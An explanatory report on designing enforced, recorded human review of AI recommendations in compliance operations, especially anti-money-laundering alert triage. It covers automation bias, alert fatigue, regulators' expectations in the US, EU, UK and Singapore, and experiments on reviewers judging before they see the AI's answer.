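# Designing enforced, structured human review of AI outputs in compliance operations

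## What enforced human review means in a compliance operation

Enforced human review requires a person to assess an AI system's recommendation, and record that assessment, before an organisation acts on the recommendation. It is used in compliance operations, the departments where banks, insurers, drug makers and public bodies carry out checks required by law or regulation. AI can read a case and propose a decision in seconds, but the organisation is still responsible for the decision, so it needs a person to examine the case and proof that they did. That proof is a structured record if it is kept in defined fields that staff can search and count, rather than in loose notes.

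### The life of an alert

Anti-money-laundering work is a good example of this arrangement. Money laundering means passing off criminal proceeds as honest income. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, US banks must send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more may involve laundering. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes the stages that lead to a SAR. It is part of the manual that US bank examiners use, which comes from the FFIEC, the council of federal bank regulators.

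Suppose a shopkeeper deposits $3,000 in cash ten times within fifteen days. Each deposit is far below $10,000, the level where routine cash reporting begins, but together they come to $30,000, and splitting cash this way is a common laundering technique. A monitoring system with a rule for such patterns flags the account and creates an alert, which is a case that somebody has to decide. The alert is not yet a suspicion, since the money may come from unusually good sales.

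With AI in the process, a model reads the alert first. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a design in which the model receives the rule that fired, the transactions, the customer's profile, the bank's own policies and any similar past cases. The model returns a recommendation (dismiss, monitor or escalate), a confidence level, a rationale that cites the evidence, and suggested next steps. For the shopkeeper, it might recommend dismissal because the shop took in similar sums the year before.

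A person then either closes the alert or escalates it for investigation, a decision called the disposition. If the alert is escalated, an investigator researches the customer and writes up a conclusion, and then one person or a committee decides whether to file a SAR. The bank has 30 calendar days to file after a review finds the activity suspicious, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. That finding can come well after the original flag. The bank keeps the report and its supporting papers for five years and may not tell the customer about the report. FFIEC's manual also advises banks to document decisions not to file, but in October 2025 the regulators stated that there is no legal requirement or expectation to do so, in answers quoted in Wipfli's *New SAR guidance*.

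Reviewers play a similar role in other compliance work. In sanctions screening, software compares the names on a payment with government lists of people and firms that a bank may not deal with, and a reviewer decides whether a match is the listed person or someone else with the same name. Drug makers collect reports of side effects. An AI can propose how serious a case is, which affects how fast the company must tell the regulator, and a safety specialist confirms or changes the proposal. An insurer's AI may recommend paying a claim or sending it to fraud investigators, and a claims handler decides.

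### Approval before the action, or monitoring alongside it

The person can have one of two roles in this process. *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring on new guidance for US bank examiners, gives the usual definitions. With a human *in* the loop, someone reviews and approves an output before it takes effect. With a human *on* the loop, someone watches the system at work and has the authority and practical ability to step in. At an alert desk with a human in the loop, no alert closes until a person has agreed. With a human on the loop, the AI closes alerts by itself while a supervisor samples the closures and can reopen them or switch the AI off.

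Regulators do not always require a person to approve each decision. The examiners' guidance lists the disposition of money-laundering alerts among its examples of higher-risk uses with a human on the loop. In The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, Alain Otaegui of the European Banking Authority likewise asked for "at least some minimum level of human on the loop" in automated customer and fraud checks. A bank that makes a person approve every closure is therefore choosing the stricter arrangement. The best reason to do so is that nobody may notice when an alert that should have been escalated is closed. A payment sent by mistake produces a complaint, but a laundering case closed by mistake may produce nothing that would lead a supervisor who watches totals to reopen it.

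The two arrangements can also work together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch results over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. It also warns that poor design can produce an illusion of human control, when overseers are responsible for harm they lack the means to prevent.

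### A policy and an enforced step

An enforced review step is an action that the software requires before the reviewer can finish a case. For example, the "close" button might stay disabled until the reviewer has opened the transaction list and chosen a reason. A written policy alone relies on each reviewer to remember and follow it, so an analyst who is behind on the day's queue can close an alert without reading it.

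US banks already face one enforced step, because FinCEN's electronic filing system rejects any SAR that leaves a "critical" field blank. But each critical field has a box for "unknown", as FFIEC explains, and ticking it satisfies the system. This kind of enforcement therefore guarantees only that the field has an entry. The examiners' guidance, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, warns against reducing human roles to "a nominal click", which software can enforce as easily as a real review.

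Designers most want to capture the override, a reviewer's decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. For example, the AI recommends closing the shopkeeper's alert, but the analyst knows that the shop shut in March and escalates it. The analyst then picks a reason code, such as "customer information out of date", from a fixed list. Hospitals use such lists too. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, "Will repeat the blood pressure measurement" was among the most common reasons that primary-care clinicians chose when they did not follow a prompt to prescribe. This code is useful because a later reader learns what the clinician meant to do instead.

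Interfaces differ in how strongly they interrupt the user. A soft stop is a warning that the user can pass after acknowledging it, such as a box that reads "two earlier alerts on this customer" above an OK button. A hard stop blocks the user until they take a specified action or another person approves. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, give the example of a doctor who must consult a pharmacist or specialist before going on. Definitions vary, so two studies of soft stops may concern quite different screens. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, for example, a soft stop requires the user to give a reason, and a warning that needs only an acknowledgement is a "passive alert".

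### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. For example, an analyst sees that the shop has shut but still closes the alert because the AI recommends it.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Over the session, the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 0% in the last ten. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them also gave a verdict before they saw the AI's, and those unaided verdicts did not get worse, so the AI was lowering the accuracy of people who could do better alone. Only 12.5%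 of participants reported afterwards that they had noticed the AI's decline. The researchers suggest automation bias and the participants' falling confidence in their own judgement as possible causes.

Deference can also depend on which way the machine errs. The teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a randomised experiment from June 2026, reviewed student work with deliberately wrong marks. When a mark was too harsh, their correction ended up 22% further from the fair mark if the original was labelled as an AI's rather than a human's. When a mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. So a bank should not assume that reviewers who correct needless escalations will also correct wrong closures.

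Alert fatigue means that people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that did not matter. For example, a doctor who has dismissed forty warnings about duplicate drugs also dismisses the next warning, which is about an allergy. False alarms can make overriding a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a range of 49% to 96% for the share of drug safety alerts that clinicians overrode.

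### An invented alert desk

In an invented example, a bank's alert desk gets 1,000 alerts a day, of which 30 are truly suspicious. The desk's AI can recommend only closing or escalating an alert. The figures are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not estimates from any real institution.

| AI's recommendation | Truly suspicious | Not suspicious | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 6 | 894 | 900 |
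| Escalate | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

It is realistic for the AI to miss some necessary escalations and make some needless ones. The full system that Torres and colleagues built scored 0.62 for escalations on synthetic data, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both errors. The bank also cannot flag fewer cases just to suit its staffing, since FFIEC instructs examiners that existing staffing alone should not set the volume of alerts.

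Reviewers encounter errors far more often in recommended escalations, where 76 in 100 are needless, than in recommended closures, where 6 in 900, or one in 150, are wrong. A reviewer who agreed with every closure without reading it would be right 149 times out of 150. If wrong closures occur at random, the chance that 150 closures in a row contain none is (149/150)^150, or about 37%, and for 300 in a row it is still about 13%. A careful reviewer can therefore check several hundred closures and find no errors because there were none.

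People are less attentive under these conditions. They miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. They also answered "nothing there" much faster when tools were rare, which is understandable because looking takes effort and a quick "no" is nearly always right.

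People miss still rarer targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives the main figures. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The desk's 0.67% lies between these bands, but players adjusted to the frequency of each item separately. If the six wrong closures are spread evenly over five laundering patterns, a reviewer meets each pattern once in 750 closures, or 0.13% of the time, which is in the band where players found only 27%.

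Adding a second reviewer, the obvious remedy, may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or harmless. When the students knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because when each voter is wrong more than half the time, the majority is even more likely to be wrong.

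All three studies used pictures, and the searchers had no AI proposing an answer, so the percentages do not apply to people reading bank files. The effect probably runs in the same direction, because a recommendation to close gives the reviewer one more reason to stop looking early.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from hospitals

Torres and colleagues had to test on synthetic alerts because real bank transaction data is confidential. Hospitals have published far more data. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and shows a warning if the two conflict. Many systems ask doctors who override the warning for a reason. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4,446,730 such warnings at two hospitals in Riyadh over two and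 a half years. Doctors overrode 4,231,743 of them, or 95.2%. The log has a reason entry for every override, but in 37.7% of cases the entry was "no overridden reason selected", which was an option on the menu.

When a doctor overrides a software alert, they carry on with a decision they had already made. When a reviewer at the alert desk overrides a recommended closure, they start an investigation and make work for colleagues. Hospitals therefore worry that staff override too often, while the greater danger at the desk is that reviewers override too rarely. The hospital figures are more useful as evidence about alert fatigue than about automation bias.

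The systems also differ. The Riyadh software applied fixed rules, and almost 80% of its warnings concerned duplicate drugs, whereas a language model weighs a whole case and writes a persuasive rationale. Two clinical pharmacists examined 307 of the overridden warnings and judged that the doctors had been right to override 79% of them. The desk's AI is right about 149 closures in 150, so a reviewer there has far more reason to agree with it and far less practice at disagreeing.

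The pharmacists could settle such questions by opening the patient's record, but a bank has no equivalent. It need not confirm that a crime took place, which is a matter for law enforcement, and SAR confidentiality limits the feedback analysts receive, so they may never learn whether a disposition was right.

The finding that carries over best to compliance is how busy people treat a form. Doctors in Riyadh typed 13,461 free-text reasons, and 68% of these were nonsense, such as a single letter repeated four times. A bank analyst with a long queue can fill a compulsory text box the same way.

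## What regulators expect of the review and its record

Binding law seldom requires an organisation to record why a reviewer agreed or disagreed with an AI. It mostly regulates outcomes. For example, a US bank must report suspicious activity however it finds it. Detailed expectations about reviewers and override records usually come from guidance, and departing from guidance is not in itself an offence. A designer should know whether the requirement behind each workflow feature comes from law or guidance, because every required field takes reviewers time to complete.

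### US guidance on AI in banks

The warning against "a nominal click" comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The OCC issued its framework for examiners on 4 November 2026 with a short bulletin, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin's title is the Trump administration's name for all AI. In a footnote to the framework, the agency discloses that it prepared the text with AI's help and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved it. The footnote does not name the reviewer or list any changes, so it is not a record of the review.

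In the framework, the OCC ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. A simple agent that can send payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal notes. Four example tiers apply this idea, with money-laundering alert disposition in Tier 2 ("High"), along with AI-assisted underwriting. According to Crowell & Moring, Tier 2 covers AI that acts directly or carries great weight in a decision, with a human on the loop. Tier 3 ("Moderate") covers decision support with a mandatory human in the loop, limited data sensitivity and reversible results.

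Requiring a person to approve every disposition is a weak argument for placing a bank's alert desk in Tier 3, because a money-laundering file is full of sensitive customer data and a wrong closure is reversible only if somebody notices it. Greenberg Traurig notes in the National Law Review that the framework has no scoring formula to settle the question. Crowell & Moring add that a bank whose risk assessment relies on human review may have to substantiate that review, and that records of approvals and interventions can help.

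According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC considers a review real only if the reviewer has expertise, information, authority and capacity. A workflow can provide evidence of each. Training records can show expertise, and a log of the documents the analyst opened can show what information they had. The system's permissions can show authority, for instance if they let an analyst escalate an alert against the AI's advice without asking a manager.

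Capacity depends largely on time, and high-volume approvals can undermine oversight. At the invented alert desk, one analyst who approved all 900 recommended closures in an eight-hour day would have 32 seconds for each, which is too little for a meaningful review even with an override button.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. The invented desk's AI, for example, looks excellent on average but recommends closing six of the day's 30 truly suspicious alerts, or 20%.

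The framework also covers what the AI is allowed to do. If a bank permits its AI only to recommend dispositions, but a software fault lets it close an alert, examiners may treat this as a control failure even if the closure was correct. The record should therefore distinguish the AI's actions from the reviewer's, so the bank can check both against their written limits.

None of this is compulsory. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Law firms nevertheless advise their clients to prepare for the questions it contains, which is prudent but not federally required. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists override procedures among the materials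 a bank might show an examiner, and Greenberg Traurig recommends keeping enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs, including approvals and overrides.

Older guidance on statistical models does not fill the gap. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their guidance on model risk, which is the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content; agentic AI, which can act by itself; and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. At the same time, the agencies withdrew their 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering compliance, along with credit-scoring guidance from 1997.

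A single alert can therefore pass through three kinds of software that regulators treat differently. A fixed rule that flags ten cash deposits in fifteen days is not a "model". A statistical score that ranks the flagged accounts is a model, so the April guidance applies to it. If a language model then recommends closing the alert, only the OCC's November framework addresses that use. The April guidance is no more binding than the framework, since the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from the guidance.

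Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC have also limited a type of formal finding, the "matter requiring attention", to actual violations of banking-related law and imprudent practices that meet a test of material financial risk. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes this as a move away from process and documentation concerns. An empty override field is unlikely to justify one of these findings. But AI does not change the bank's duties under the Bank Secrecy Act, and Crowell & Moring warn that errors in alert disposition can breach them.

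Supervisors may soon care more about whether errors are isolated. The federal agencies have proposed rules for anti-money-laundering programmes, and under the Federal Reserve's version, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Six unrelated wrong closures might be bad luck, but if all six involve the same kind of shell company, they suggest a fault in the system. A bank can find that pattern much more easily if its review records are searchable.

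### How much a US bank has to write down

The Treasury no longer expects banks to document a decision not to file a SAR, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (9 October 2025). If a bank chooses to document the decision anyway, "a short, concise statement" will be enough in most cases, though the bank may consider writing more when an investigation is complex.

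This was a deliberate retreat from earlier practice. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, regulators often demanded extensive documentation, and enforcement lawyers sometimes second-guessed decisions that a bank had not exhaustively justified. Banks responded by writing defensively. In remarks quoted in Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, Treasury Under Secretary Hurley acknowledged the industry's complaint about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation".

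FinCEN's answer concerns the filing decision, which usually follows an investigation. The answers do not mention closing an alert, which happens a stage earlier. It would be odd to require more explanation for a cleared alert than for a cleared investigation, so a bank can reasonably apply the same modest standard to both.

Also requiring a one-minute note on each of the desk's 900 recommended closures would take 15 hours of staff time a day. If most of those notes repeat the AI's rationale, the bank would gain very little from that time.

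A short note can still record the fact that matters. According to the same answers, transactions near the $10,000 cash-reporting level do not by themselves oblige a bank to file. The bank needs at least a reason to suspect that the customer designed them to avoid the reporting rules. A note on the shopkeeper's deposits such as "matches last December's takings" is therefore useful because it addresses their purpose. "Reviewed, no concerns" is just as short but doesn't give a later reader the reason for the decision.

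Records can also count against a bank. If an analyst notes that the shop shut in March and then closes the alert anyway, the note is evidence that the bank had reason to suspect something. Writing less, which some lawyers may consider safer, would make it harder for the bank to discover that an analyst had misunderstood the case, and the customer could go on laundering money through the account.

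A bank has less freedom when it files a report. Federal rules require it to keep the report's supporting documentation for five years (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations), and the review of the escalated alert may well be part of that documentation. A designer should therefore plan to store escalations for five years. No comparable federal rule covers the notes on closed alerts.

### Which compliance uses the EU AI Act covers

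The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count. Triaging a bank's money-laundering alerts is not on the list. The entry on creditworthiness covers AI that scores a person's credit, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. Alert triage falls outside that entry because it does not assess whether anyone can repay a loan, so it does not need the fraud exception that people often cite. If the bank reused the AI's output in lending decisions, the entry could apply.

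Among other compliance uses, AI is high-risk if an insurer uses it to assess risk or set prices for individuals' life or health cover, or if a public authority uses it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits or whose benefits to withdraw. The list does not include AI that sorts insurance claims for fraud investigation or AI that sorts reports of a drug's side effects.

A listed system can remain high-risk even when a human reviews its output. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human's assessment, but never those that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. A credit model that only makes recommendations will usually profile applicants and so remain high-risk.

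The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both dates. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how it worked and notice risks. The article does not require the log to include reviewers' reasons, and it requires the reviewer's identity only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. For that use, two people must also separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

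The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including through suitable interface tools. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. If accepting an output takes one click but rejecting it takes a ten-field form and a manager's signature, the interface might technically allow an override, but it would be hard to defend as effective oversight.

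Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system in use. It must also keep any automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

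Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Unusually, the law names a psychological tendency without describing how to counter it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), object that the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, while the deployer controls much of what causes the bias, including workloads and the setting in which people use the system. For example, a provider could add a warning to every screen, but the deployer could still give reviewers only 30 seconds per case.

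Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether awareness is the right thing to regulate. It is hard to prove what a reviewer was aware of, and a person can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong recommendation at the end of a long shift. They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty becomes more specific as the evidence improves.

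The Act's defenders can fairly answer that a detailed rule might lock a poor remedy into law, and that Article 26 does place duties on the deployer. The designer still has to choose what evidence to rely on. A training certificate would show that someone told the reviewer about automation bias, but an organisation has to test reviewers to find out whether they catch the AI's mistakes.

### When a decision affects a person

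Data-protection law applies more widely than the AI Act, because it does not depend on a list of high-risk uses. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

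A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if a human merely passes on the machine's answer. The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

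The judges wanted to avoid leaving applicants without an explanation. If only the lender counted as having made a decision, applicants would have to ask the lender, which generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The judgment concerned a score that passed from one company to another, so it does not settle cases where a bank's own staff review its own AI. Its reasoning is still a warning to any organisation whose reviewers nearly always agree with a machine.

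At the alert desk, this matters for escalations, which can end with the bank freezing or closing an account. If staff restricted the accounts in nearly all of the 100 cases that the AI escalates each day, 76 of them needlessly, a customer could argue that the AI had made the decision. Records of staff rejecting the AI's escalations would be the bank's best answer. Closing an alert does the customer no harm, so Article 22 offers no protection against wrong closures, which harm the public instead.

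But a high rate of agreement does not prove that reviewers are approving the AI's outputs without checking them. On the desk's recommended closures, a perfect reviewer and one who never opened a file would differ in only one case in 150. To tell them apart, a regulator needs to know what the reviewers looked at and what they did when the AI was wrong.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation assessing its own process must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act allows more automated decisions than the EU rule, but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision can still obtain information about it, make their case, contest it and have a human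 intervene.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation against other information and to have the authority and competence to go against it. It also expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. This comes closer than any other expectation in this area to requiring structured override records, but it is guidance on how to comply, not a separate law, so an organisation could use another convincing way to prove meaningful involvement.

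### Europe's coming rules on money laundering

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024 will matter more to a European alert desk than the AI Act. It applies to banks from 10 July 2027 and lets them make automated and AI-assisted decisions under certain conditions. For example, a decision to refuse or end a customer relationship must involve "meaningful human intervention". The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity.

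The regulation also requires a bank to keep a record of its assessment of potentially suspicious activity, including the information it considered and the result, whether or not it files a report. An analyst in Frankfurt who decides that the shopkeeper's deposits are innocent will therefore have to record that assessment, which FinCEN says federal law does not require of an analyst in New York. The regulation does not mention AI recommendations here, but an AI's rationale that the analyst relied on is plausibly part of the information considered. A bank that works in both places would do well to design a record that meets the regulation's requirements but is short enough to fit FinCEN's position.

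### Singapore's proportionate approach

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's financial institutions, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in a November 2025 consultation paper. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. The controls, including human oversight, would depend on the rating. Reliance is the most useful of the three measures for an alert desk, because it can change even when the software doesn't. If analysts gradually stop opening files, the bank is relying on the AI more heavily than it assumed in its original assessment.

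MAS guidelines are not legally binding, and breaching one is not an offence. But how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk, so a bank in Singapore has a practical reason to be able to explain its choices.

### Electronic records in drug companies

The US rule 21 CFR Part 11, which long predates language models, covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies, including drug makers, to keep. The system must keep a secure audit trail that automatically records who created, changed or deleted an entry and when. A change must not hide the earlier entry. If a safety specialist changes an AI's classification of a side effect from "not serious" to "serious" in a record the rule covers, both values must remain visible.

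Part 11 also comes closer than most banking rules to requiring enforced steps. It calls for checks that enforce the permitted order of events, where appropriate. For example, software might block final approval until a specialist has completed the medical review. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Recording that meaning is worth copying elsewhere, because it shows whether the signer agreed with the content or only saw it.

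The EU's rules for drug manufacturing include a similar text, Annex 11, which adds that companies should document why they change or delete important data. It covers factories and their laboratories, while separate EU rules cover reports of side effects. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 on AI in manufacturing. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person will review its output, the draft would require records of that review and, in some cases, a check of every output. This principle is sensible for banks too, since a bank that relies on reviewers to make up for a weak AI should be able to prove that they catch its errors.

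### The duties and the evidence for them

The table below turns these rules into evidence that a workflow should be able to produce on request. The evidence column contains practical suggestions, and few of the rules prescribe a format.

| Duty | Evidence that would satisfy it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Report suspicious activity (US) | Disposition, time, and the facts that the analyst had | Binding |
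| Keep documents that support a filed SAR (US) | Review of the escalated alert, stored with the report for five years | Binding |
| Explain a decision not to file (US) | One specific sentence, longer in complex cases | Optional |
| Make review more than "a nominal click" (OCC) | Approvals, overrides, files opened, time available per case, reviewers' permissions | Guidance for examiners; no new requirements |
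| Keep the AI within its approved purpose (OCC) | Separate logs of AI and human actions, compared with written limits | Guidance for examiners; no new requirements |
| Log a high-risk system's operation (AI Act, Articles 12 and 26) | Automatic event logs, usually kept for at least six months | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Enable effective oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Working override and stop functions, explanation of limits, measures on automation bias | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
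| Assign competent overseers (AI Act, Article 26) | Training records, written authority, staffing plans | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Respect limits on solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Cases in which reviewers weighed other facts and rejected the AI's output | Binding |
| Record assessments of suspicious activity (EU) | Information considered and result, for cleared cases as well as reported ones | Binding from July 2027 |
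| Provide safeguards where a decision lacks meaningful human involvement (UK) | Notice to the person, a route to contest the decision, a human who can change it | Binding |
| Log overrides with reasons (UK) | Searchable override records with a reason for each | Regulator's guidance |
| Match oversight to risk (Singapore) | AI inventory, risk ratings, and checks on how heavily staff rely on the AI | Guidelines that can affect MAS's risk assessment |
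| Preserve the history of electronic records (FDA, Part 11) | Audit trail with old and new values, and signatures with a stated meaning | Binding |
| Document reasons for changing important data (EU, Annex 11) | A reason attached to each change or deletion | Official manufacturing guidance that inspectors apply |

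## Whether the reviewer should judge before seeing the AI's recommendation

A careful analyst and one who merely agrees with the AI can leave almost identical records. Making analysts commit to a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation helps because the record then shows what they thought before the AI could influence them. This is a stronger reason for doing it than improving accuracy. In experiments, judging first tends to make people follow the AI less, including when the AI is right, so it has not reliably improved accuracy overall. The evidence comes mostly from medicine, shopping and online puzzles, not from alert desks.

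### Four orders of work

| Order | Steps | What the record can prove | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | The analyst sees the file and the AI's answer together, then decides | The analyst had a chance to disagree, and sometimes did | Lowest |
| Recommendation on request | The analyst reads the file and can press a button to see the AI's answer | Whether and when the analyst asked for it | Depends on how soon analysts press the button |
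| Own judgement first | The analyst enters a disposition, the software locks it and reveals the AI's answer, and the analyst then keeps or changes the disposition | What the analyst thought before and after seeing the answer | A full reading of every file, plus a second look when the answers differ |
| Two independent judgements | Two assessors decide without seeing each other's answers, and a third person settles disagreements | How often the assessors agree, and how the third person resolved each dispute | About double if both assessors are people, plus the disputes |

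Showing the recommendation on request works only if analysts read the file first. Some may request it as soon as they open the file, though the bank could detect this from timestamps. Analysts also choose when to ask, and probably ask more often on harder alerts, so the bank cannot measure the AI's influence by comparing alerts where they asked with those where they didn't.

Locking in the reviewer's first judgement allows a fairer comparison of their decisions before and after they see the AI's recommendation. In the quiz experiment of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams recorded a guess before they saw any AI suggestions, so the researchers could compare it with the same team's later answer. At the alert desk, an analyst might first escalate the shopkeeper's alert, then change their mind after seeing a recommendation to close it. The bank would learn that the recommendation had led the analyst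 to drop a suspicion, which the final disposition alone would not show.

But the lock does not prove that the analyst read anything. Someone who always enters "close" will be right 97% of the time. The software must therefore also require the analyst to enter something from the file. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, the key evidence and their confidence from 0 to 100% before they see a language model's output. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the model or makes people stick to a mistaken first opinion.

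Researchers who need reliable answers to test an AI against often collect two independent judgements. In *Towards Accountable AI in Eye Disease Diagnosis*, for example, two experts graded photographs of the eye, and a senior investigator decided the severity when their gradings led to different results. This avoids the problem with majority votes on rare events, because one suspicious assessor is enough to get a case a further look. If two analysts each independently missed half of the desk's six wrong closures, only one or two would get past both. In practice, analysts with the same training probably miss many of the same cases. A second reading also doubles the work. At five minutes per file, reading the 900 recommended closures once takes 75 hours a day, and reading them again takes another 75.

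Using the AI as one of the two assessors is cheaper. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested a related arrangement on the scans of 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or a radiologist read each scan first, and a second radiologist, who could see the first reader's marks, then confirmed or changed them. The second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a colleague, the opposite of what we would expect from automation bias. The AI also raised more false alarms than the human first readers. In ordinary screening, an estimated 20.8% of women would have been recalled for further tests when the AI read first, compared with 16.8% when a radiologist did.

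### Experiments on judging first

Interest in these designs owes much to an experiment on cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) asked 199 people to find the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in photographs of meals and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to press a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds.

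When the AI was wrong, participants in the three forcing designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They followed the AI's mistake 48% of the time instead of 64%. But people with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of these cases, so the forcing designs prevented only part of the harm from the AI's mistakes. Across all the meals, participants did about equally well with the forcing designs (57%) and the immediate ones (56%), and results did not differ significantly between the button, the first answer and the wait. Participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a bank that chooses the workflow its analysts like best may get one that does less to reduce overreliance.

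Specialists gained less from judging first. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight made a provisional diagnosis first. Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. The first group's accuracy was 91% and the second's was 90%, while the AI alone scored 94%.

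Although the totals were similar, on the findings where the correct answer was clearest, radiologists who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although the researchers had expected judging first to take longer.

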